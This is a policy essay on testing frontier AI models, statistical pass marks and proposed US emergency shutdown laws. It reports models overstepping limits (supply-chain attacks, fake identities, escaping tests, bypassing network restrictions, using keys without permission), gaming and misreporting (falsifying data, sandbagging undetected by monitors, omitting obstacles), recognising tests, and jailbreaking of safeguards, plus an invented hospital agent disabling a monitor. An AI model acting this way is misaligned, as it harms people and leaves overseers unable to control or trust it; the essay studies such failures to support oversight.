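Testers check safeguards by attacking them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AISI team that used a program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

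AISI's testers needed about 40 times longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models than in the previous one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time rose from minutes to several hours, but the testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, about as many chip-hours as Developer B's entire training run, though on a slower class of chip.

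An official can use such results to estimate how much effort an attack takes. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user but not a foreign intelligence service. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, other attackers can use it with almost no effort until the developer finds and blocks it.

### Tests of behaviour under pressure

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. To test for this, OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer, as a shortcut, in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In another test, a second model blocked a risky command, and testers checked whether the first model tried to get around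 the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

Astra behaved very differently in another AISI test, which simulated a difficult hacking exercise where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people download and trust. It wrote malicious contributions to an outside project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

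The two sets of results show that finding no danger in a test does not prove there is none. Both testers looked for attacks on systems outside the assigned task. OpenAI found none in its test but warned that this did not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a higher figure from AISI's public account of 28 September. By that count, Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5's zero came from a smaller set of tests. An official would have to know which runs each figure covers before comparing 12% or 29.2% with a pass mark.

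### Trials with people

A capability test shows what a model can do by itself. To learn whether the model helps an untrained person do something dangerous, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without it, then compare how many in each group succeed at a harmless task that needs similar skills.

The evidence so far is mixed. According to the British government's summary of AISI's work, models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. In a randomised biology trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completion of the whole laboratory procedure between novices with AI models and novices with only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

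Small trials are also hard to interpret when few people succeed. Suppose 75 volunteers work without a model and 4 succeed, while 75 others work with one and 8 succeed. The model may have doubled the success rate, but chance alone would fairly often produce a gap that large. A trial big enough to settle the question could take so long that the developer replaces the model before it ends.

### What a clean record proves

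For tests that count failures, statistics give a precise limit on what a perfect score can prove. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If Developer A's model fails none of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound falls to 0.03%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, a 0.03% failure rate would mean 300 failures a day.

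Safety tests can easily miss rare failures. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Long tests make large samples expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs without a failure, enough to put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, would cost about $500,000. An upper bound of 1 in a million would take 3 million such runs and cost about $500 million, more than twice the computing cost of training A's model.

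The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If testers write 100 scenarios and run each one 100 times, they have 10,000 runs but only 100 situations, and for a new situation the bound is closer to 3% than 0.03%. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. The formula gives a bound of 0.015%, but only for that task with that explanation. Attackers weaken the assumption further because they search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure and repeat whatever works.

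### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo checks for this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. At one high-effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

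The effect of test recognition on the 3/n bound depends on how the model reacts. Suppose Developer A's model passes 10,000 trials, but recognises half of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 5,000 trials are informative, so the bound doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound on its behaviour in real use. Testers can't fix this by discarding the trials in which the model mentions a test, because it may recognise others without mentioning it.

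A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. AISI's supply-chain result may also overstate the danger. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and if it attacks only when it correctly concludes that they are, the attacks are weaker evidence of danger. But AISI had reason not to dismiss them, because in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

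OpenAI has tried to get round the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, let Astra continue each from where the record left off, and had a monitor flag misconduct. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases (0.063%) for Astra, such as using a secret key without permission, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Replays are closer to real use than invented scenarios, but Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original records. The tasks also came from software engineers at one company, who use a model differently from hospitals or criminals.

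The problem is growing, though not steadily. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects later models to suspect a test at all times unless OpenAI changes course. Earlier, according to the trade outlet Forkast, Apollo's rate had fallen from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figures were higher.

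### How officials might set a pass mark

Suppose the agency decides that a model working unsupervised may take a seriously harmful, unauthorised action in at most 1 of every 1,000 long tasks, and requires the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to fall below that limit. Developer A then needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once in n trials, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and A needs roughly 4,750 trials in total with no second failure.

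Officials would have to fix the number of trials in advance. A model that fails 1 task in 1,000 on average has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If its developer could discard each failed batch and start again, the chance of getting a clean batch within 20 tries would be 64%.

A strict rule also rejects some good models. A model that fails only 1 task in 10,000 is ten times safer than the limit requires, but has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The agency could reduce such mistakes by using a larger sample and allowing a few failures, but this would make the test more expensive.

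Based on AISI's results, Astra would not meet this mark. Even with the more explicit instructions, 2 attacks in 500 runs give an upper bound on its attack rate of about 1.3%, well above 0.1%. But AISI tested Astra without OpenAI's usual protections against hacking. An agency that licensed the whole product would test it with those protections on, and Astra might then pass. If a developer planned to publish a model's weights, the agency would have to test the model without such protections, because users could remove them.

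The threshold of 1 in 1,000 is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. It may be too strict for a deleted file, and it is far too lax for help with a nerve agent. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it published AISI's finding of 60 attacks in 499 runs. The company judged that its safeguards and Astra's better results on other tests were enough to justify the release. Under a permit law, an official would make that decision.

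### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal test of its models' hacking skills. METR investigated the breach and found that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own with software tools) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

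According to Roll Call, an unreleased model took part in the breach, so a permit required only for release would not have covered it. The breach also happened during the kind of test that a permit office would require.

Government testers have had a similar failure. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 122 runs of two hacking exercises between 25 and 28 July produced 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. OpenAI explained that AISI had given the agents internet access to make their working conditions closer to a human attacker's.

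AISI faced a trade-off because a sealed test is safer but less realistic, and models are more likely to recognise it as a test. A law that requires developers to run thousands of trials with the safeguards off will also create more chances for a model to escape, so it should set containment rules for those trials. It must also specify how its emergency powers apply during testing, as the AI Kill Switch Act does by making an exception.

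### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after its own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the model was less prone to give up on hard tasks than its predecessor, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and did not always report its actions accurately.

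No law required OpenAI to refuse. The company gave up a major product days before its developer conference, which is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on bad results even when doing so hurts its business. But OpenAI had unusual reasons for caution that month, since its agents had recently broken into Australian government websites and the press and politicians were watching. A developer with less public attention and less money might have decided differently.

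OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do next. It published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it dropped GPT-6.1. According to the passages thezvi quotes, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may well have been better than GPT-6.1 on this, but without a published pass mark, nobody outside the company can check whether both models had to meet the same standard.

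The episode supports the main reply to sceptics, that imperfect tests still catch known dangers. OpenAI's tests caught a problem before the public had the model. Its test of respecting warnings was also useful for comparing models, because those that did better on it tended to do better in real use, though the exact rates differed. AISI built its supply-chain test from earlier incidents and found the same behaviour in Astra, though it called the search for new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

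A permit office would therefore have good reason to refuse a model that had failed a well-designed test, but much weaker reason to treat a pass as proof of safety. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies to relying on a pass in this way. An office could guard against this by granting permits for limited uses and a limited time.

### Safety cases, repeat tests and earlier permits

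AISI has worked on connecting test results to decisions through safety cases, which it defines as structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. For example, Developer A might claim that offering its model to 200 hospitals would not help anyone make a nerve agent. It would have to show that the model cannot give such help or that its safeguards block it, that testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, and that the model did not deliberately underperform. A judge could reject the whole case if one necessary step failed.

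The last step would be hard to establish for some models. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately perform badly without its monitors noticing. A safety case can't fill that gap in the evidence, and a developer writing its own case has a strong incentive to play it down. But the format makes the assumption visible, whereas a table of scores can leave it unstated.

Repeat testing can replace results that have gone out of date. The 2024 model law would already require a new permit for a substantially changed model, and an agency could also order new tests when testers develop harder ones. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy became public three months after the model's release, and officials would have to consider such a result if permits expired after six months. OpenAI has already promised to run continuous automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards during deployment. New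 results would come too late to withdraw a model whose weights had been published.

Neither safety cases for release nor later retests would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Preventing it would have required rules that apply during development, such as the training permit in the 2024 model law. Officials deciding on a training permit have no finished model to test, so they would have to judge the developer's predictions and precautions. Predictions are the weaker basis for a decision. Even AISI, whose job is to test these systems, was wrong about how long Zero Energy would last.

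A developer's precautions are easier to inspect than a model's safety. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. A training permit could set a maximum time between alert and shutdown, and inspectors could check it with unannounced drills. To avoid adding 60 days to each new generation of models, the agency could approve a developer's test environment once a year instead of reviewing every run.

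## Proposed emergency orders: triggers, measures and review

An unannounced drill can show that Developer A is able to stop a model within minutes. In a real emergency, A might still hesitate, because it would lose customers if it stopped the model over a false alarm. Two bills in Congress and both of the Center for AI Policy's model laws would therefore let federal officials order a developer to act. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would make that decision, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The drafts do name the official who would decide, but are much vaguer about what would justify an order.

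### A presidential emergency in the model laws

Under the 2024 model law, as thezvi summarizes it, the President could declare an emergency over a national security risk related to AI. The emergency could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time, the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, require extra precautions, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other lawful action that the new agency's head thought necessary against an imminent major security risk.

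Officials could also use these powers against developers that did not cause the emergency. If one company's model started attacking power stations, officials could halt training at a rival that had done nothing wrong and take its model weights. That might make sense if the rival's model had the same flaw, but the summary mentions no requirement to show a connection.

thezvi dislikes states of emergency and accepts that a government may invent one to escape ordinary law. He defends the power anyway, because he sees no good alternative. If a President learns that an AI system poses an imminent threat, waiting for Congress to pass a law would take too long. He also thinks the government already has this power in practice, and would rather see it written down than used under another name. This is a good argument for some emergency power, but it doesn't justify a full year. A President who has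 to stop a model tonight could ask Congress for an extension within weeks.

The Center for AI Policy kept emergency powers in the 2025 version of its proposal. If the government had to compensate innocent parties hurt by an order, officials would have a reason to keep orders short and narrow. But they might also act too slowly when the evidence was uncertain and the compensation could be large.

### Building the switch

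An order achieves little if the developer has no quick way to carry it out. The Kill Switch Act, as Lieu filed it in the U.S. Congress, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to write rules on this. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps companies defend their networks. Each covered company would have to be able to

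- stop the model from producing answers,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and
- shut the whole system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures that match the severity of the risk. A company might slow the model, cut its computing power, disable one capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the bill as establishing this graduated framework. The bill's text is weaker than that description, because a Secretary could consider these measures, reject them and require only the four basic abilities.

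Homeland Security would have 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system. Oddly, these could come up to three months after the binding rules, so a company might have to build its shutdown switch before seeing the government's advice.

California's SB 1047 would have imposed the duty earlier, requiring developers to have a shutdown capability before they began training. The capability would have had to cover both training and finished models under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to write down in advance the conditions for using it. The Kill Switch Act has no such requirement, though one would be useful because an engineer can act on an alert faster if the company has already decided what to do. But SB 1047 would have left the shutdown decision to the developer and would not have created a federal-style emergency order.

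Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also let the company control the switch. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said that anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to include one. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors until humans can no longer control them.

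On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection blocks. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy refused because it could delay action. Paul's objection doesn't show how many other senators would vote for the bill. Eight days later Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

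Paul's objection is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, because the Act's cost and revenue tests exclude most medical software. But the Act could still cover a large company that sold a prescription tool built on A's model.

If only the developer may use the shutdown switch, it can act within minutes, because it understands its own system and doesn't first have to explain the problem to an official. But the developer also loses revenue when it stops the model, while other people suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. Lieu's bill addresses this by requiring the company to build the switch and letting the government order its use. His office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That result is equally consistent with Kennedy's bill, so it is weak evidence that voters want Homeland Security to give the orders.

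Many customers could not stop a misbehaving agent themselves. Kiteworks, a software company that sells security products, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks benefits from such findings, but even if the true figure is much lower, many of A's customers would depend on A's switch.

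### What counts as an incident

Homeland Security could issue an order under the Kill Switch Act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
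- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Examples of lost control include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. These count even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

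Read literally, the bill covers many small failures. If customers gave A's model a million tasks a day and it misbehaved at the 0.063% rate of GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's replays of past work, about 630 tasks a day might qualify as incidents. A would have to report each one, and any of them could support an emergency order.

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. The bill addresses this risk by requiring orders to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. If a model used one secret key without permission, an official could justify suspending an account but would struggle to justify a national shutdown. Proportionality is a useful limit, though A would usually have to obey an order before disputing it.

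The best time to stop a model that hides its actions from a monitor is before it has harmed anyone. A narrow list could also miss kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. But the broad definition works better for reports than for orders, because an unnecessary report does far less harm than an unnecessary shutdown. Congress could keep the full list for reporting and require serious harm, or a credible risk of it, before allowing an order.

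In another respect, the trigger is too narrow because it requires an incident to have already occurred. Homeland Security could not act on a danger that testers had found but nobody had yet exploited. If A learned that its released model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, that discovery alone would not be a covered incident.

Some of the bill's supporters describe a wider power. In the press release, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the passage on companies' graduated measures, not in the one on government orders. Lieu's office also says the bill addresses the problem that led the Commerce Department to restrict two Anthropic models in June. The office says the department acted because of the models' advanced hacking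 capabilities. Homeland Security could not have issued the same restriction under this bill unless one of the models had also misbehaved, because a capability alone is not an incident.

### The exception for testing

The bill may also not cover the Hugging Face breach, the other case Lieu's office cites. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test.

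Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the exercise it had set them. It could also rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which may not require a controlled environment. Homeland Security's reading fits the purpose of the exception better, but a court could accept either.

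OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved, but that is a smaller obstacle to an order. Once a company qualifies because of a product it sells, the bill appears to cover its unreleased systems too, so Homeland Security could probably issue an order about one.

Some exception is necessary because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If developers had to report every attack in a test like AISI's, where Astra made 60, they would have a reason to run fewer tests. Congress could keep the exception for attacks inside a simulation but end it as soon as a system takes unauthorised action on a computer outside the test environment, such as one at a real company.

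The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closer to this. Its definition of a critical safety incident exempts cases where a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to bring out deception, but it has no testing exception for loss of control. Emergency orders under the Act can also restrict a model's development and internal use, so they could apply before release.

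### An invented incident, hour by hour

Assume the Kill Switch Act becomes law as written and A earns $700 million from its model in 2027. A is then a covered company in 2028. Its customers include 200 hospitals, which use the model as an agent to maintain their computer networks.

| Time | What happens | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14 March, 02:00 | At one hospital, the agent turns off a security monitor that is slowing its work. It finds an administrator's password and uses it to enter other hospitals' systems. | This already counts as loss of control, though nobody is hurt. |
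| 03:00 | A's own monitors raise an alert. A suspends that hospital's account and starts investigating. | A has 15 days to report the incident. It has no duty to do anything more yet. |
| 08:00 | Pharmacy systems fail at 12 hospitals. One of them calls Homeland Security. | The department may investigate and subpoena documents and testimony. |
| 12:00 | After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary orders A to block every use of the model that involves administrator access. | The order must be proportionate. A has no right to a hearing first. |
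| 13:00 | A blocks those uses, saves the model's weights and activity logs, warns the hospitals and confirms that it has obeyed. | A must do the last three "as soon as practicable". The department then verifies compliance, for instance by inspecting A's site. |
| Thursday 16 March, 12:00 | A asks the Secretary to reconsider, just within the 48-hour limit. | The order stays in force. |
| Tuesday 21 March, 12:00 | Homeland Security has not replied. | After five days, silence counts as a refusal. |
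| Wednesday 29 March | A submits its incident report. | This is the last day for the report. |
| Mid-May | A's time to go to court runs out. | A has 60 days from the order to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. |

In this example the government acts on the first day only because a hospital calls. A could lawfully wait until 29 March to report the incident, long after the damage was done. Fifteen days is reasonable for a full report, since engineers may need that long to find the cause, but it is too long for a warning. The bill could require a short notice within a few hours and keep the 15-day limit for the full report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but even that would have been too late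 for the 12 hospitals.

The Secretary in the example chose a narrow measure. The Secretary could also have ordered a complete shutdown, which could have harmed hospitals using the model safely. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but it doesn't repeat that requirement for orders, so A would have to argue that an order that endangered patients was disproportionate.

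After an incident, the Secretary could also order A to suspend a user account the Secretary had identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or A's terms of service. Proportionality should limit this to accounts connected with the incident, though this limit is not explicit in the text.

A's request for reconsideration goes to the same Secretary who issued the order, so a court is the more independent check. The bill does not specify whether a court case would suspend the order. Under ordinary federal practice, the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

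### The rival power at Commerce

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a separate emergency power. The forum commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says the Act is still a "visibility bill at heart", but now has "a big stick attached".

The Commerce Department could restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a single incident involving help with certain weapons, serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An agent spreading through the computer systems of 200 hospitals might qualify, though a stolen password at one hospital probably would not.

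The power works in two stages. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination, which Commerce can make before any technical assessment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and Commerce must make a new finding each time it renews the order. Commerce must lift an order once the danger has passed.

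If Commerce served A with a provisional order on 14 March, A could ask for a hearing until 24 March. Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request, by 23 April at the latest, and the order would expire on 28 April unless a final order replaced it. At the hearing, Commerce would have to share the information behind its decision and show that adequate evidence supported it. The Kill Switch Act doesn't require either of these when A asks for reconsideration.

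The FRONTIER Act restricts access to courts more tightly. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one. If Commerce let a provisional order run for 45 days and never issued a final one, A would apparently have no ordinary way to challenge it. A complete shutdown of that length would cost A about $86 million in revenue. However, Commerce could not issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

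Unless Commerce decided otherwise, an order would also apply to any new model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's weights or answers, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the restricted model into a new one and releasing that.

The three designs compare as follows:

| | Model law, 2024 | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | President; the new agency's head has a role in choosing measures | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Secretary of Commerce |
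| Trigger | National security risk related to AI | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Strongest measures | General moratorium; seizure of weights | Shutdown of the company's system | Suspension of a model's development, release or internal use |
| Time limit | One year without Congress | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Does a challenge suspend the order? | The summary gives no rule | Not a request for reconsideration; the bill is silent on court cases | No, unless the court orders it |
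| Highest penalty for defiance | 10 to 25 years in prison | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

### Homeland Security or Commerce

Homeland Security is a sensible choice for incidents like the one at the hospitals. CISA already works with hospitals, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure, so it has staff who know what an attack or a shutdown might damage. Its staff can also read network logs and trace an intruder.

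CISA has less experience with AI models. The government's AI testing body is part of the Commerce Department, and the Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult Commerce but not to follow its advice. An official judging whether a model could help make a nerve agent would need Commerce's testers much more than CISA's network specialists.

Which department is better suited therefore depends on what triggers an order. If officials must wait for an incident, they need investigators, which suits Homeland Security, but if they may act on a risk that has not yet caused harm, they need people who can test models, which suits Commerce. Critics could fairly worry that Commerce would be reluctant to stop a leading product because it also promotes American industry. That role might also help it notice when a shutdown would do more harm than the fault.

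The two bills would conflict if both passed as written. The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through its own procedure. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security might then be able to suspend a model over a past incident with modest consequences but have to leave the gravest threats to Commerce. Congress would need to say which department takes over when an incident becomes more dangerous.

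### Speed against evidence

Officials will rarely be certain in the first few hours. A simple calculation shows why they may still be right to act. Let p be the chance that the system is really causing harm, H the harm per hour that an order would prevent, and C the hourly cost of the order. An order is worth its cost when

p × H > C.

Suppose a complete block on A's model would cost A and its customers $500,000 an hour, and a real attack would do $20 million of damage an hour. A block then makes sense whenever p, the chance that the attack is real, is above 2.5%. Blocking only administrator access might cost $50,000 an hour. If that prevented the same damage, the threshold would fall to 0.25%. With these invented figures, even weak evidence justifies a brief and narrow order.

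Once the hospitals have replaced their passwords and repaired their systems over the following weeks, the damage an order prevents might fall to $600,000 an hour. A complete block would then make sense only if p were above 83%. By that time investigators should also have much better evidence, so requiring it would be less of a burden.

The FRONTIER Act's two stages fit this pattern. It requires only a preliminary judgment at the start and a written finding later. The Kill Switch Act uses one standard throughout and doesn't specify how much evidence the Secretary needs to determine that an incident has occurred.

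Officials can't know these numbers during an attack, and their errors are likely to lean one way. The public will blame a Secretary who lets a disaster happen more than one who closes a product unnecessarily, so a cautious official may overestimate both p and H. A quick outside review would correct some of these mistakes. It would work better if officials had to record their reasons at the time, because a judge could then compare them with the evidence available that day. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on the incident and the order, but sets no deadline. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress a copy of each order within three days.

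### When an order should end

The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for the order and gives A no formal way to ask for release after the first 48 hours. If A repaired its model in the third week, it could ask the Secretary informally or go to court, but neither would have a deadline to respond. Under the FRONTIER Act, A could apply to have the order lifted, and Commerce would have to reply within 14 days. Each day of a complete shutdown would cost A about $1.9 million in revenue.

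The case for an open-ended order is that a dangerous model does not become safe just because 45 or 90 days have passed. If orders expired automatically and an official missed a renewal deadline, an unrepaired model could return to hospitals. Lieu's bill avoids that risk, and the duty to act proportionately gives A an argument against an order that is no longer needed. But A would have to take that argument to court, and its 60 days to do so might run out before the order became excessive.

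Congress adopted a compromise in an earlier law on chemical plants, which it let lapse in 2023. Homeland Security could issue emergency orders, but if it didn't finish reviewing a plant's challenge within 30 days, the order ended automatically unless the Secretary stated in writing that the imminent threat continued, according to the statute's text on CustomsMobile. Inaction by officials therefore favored the company, whereas it favors the government under the Kill Switch Act. The chemical rule would suit AI orders well, because the Secretary could keep a dangerous model offline with one written determination.

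### What defiance would cost

The Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions. A developer with revenue of about $2 million a day would have no financial reason to disobey an emergency order, because the maximum fine is about ten times that revenue. A developer earning $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could pay the same fine and keep four-fifths of its revenue. Fines set as a percentage of revenue would deter companies of different sizes more evenly.

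Homeland Security could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which would take longer than most emergencies last. To act faster, it could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, and a company that ignored the order could be punished for contempt. Under the FRONTIER Act, once the government showed that a company had violated an emergency order, or was about to, the court would have to order compliance without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

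Prison terms could deter executives whose companies can afford the fines. The 2024 model law would apply its felony penalty to people who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power. It would therefore not punish the developer of an open-weight model for failing to delete copies on other people's computers.

The Kill Switch Act also contains a grace period that could undermine its main purpose. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but the exemption also appears to cover a shutdown switch that fails during an emergency. A company could receive an emergency order, find that its switch did not work, repair it four weeks later and face no penalty. Congress could limit the grace period to minor faults in reports and records. Homeland Security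 could also use its rules to require regular drills, which the bill does not mention, so that companies would discover broken switches before an emergency.

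## What a shutdown can achieve: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Officials have already forced one shutdown without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, six weeks before Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide.

### From release to return

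Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

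Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Fortune (2026) cited reports that the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

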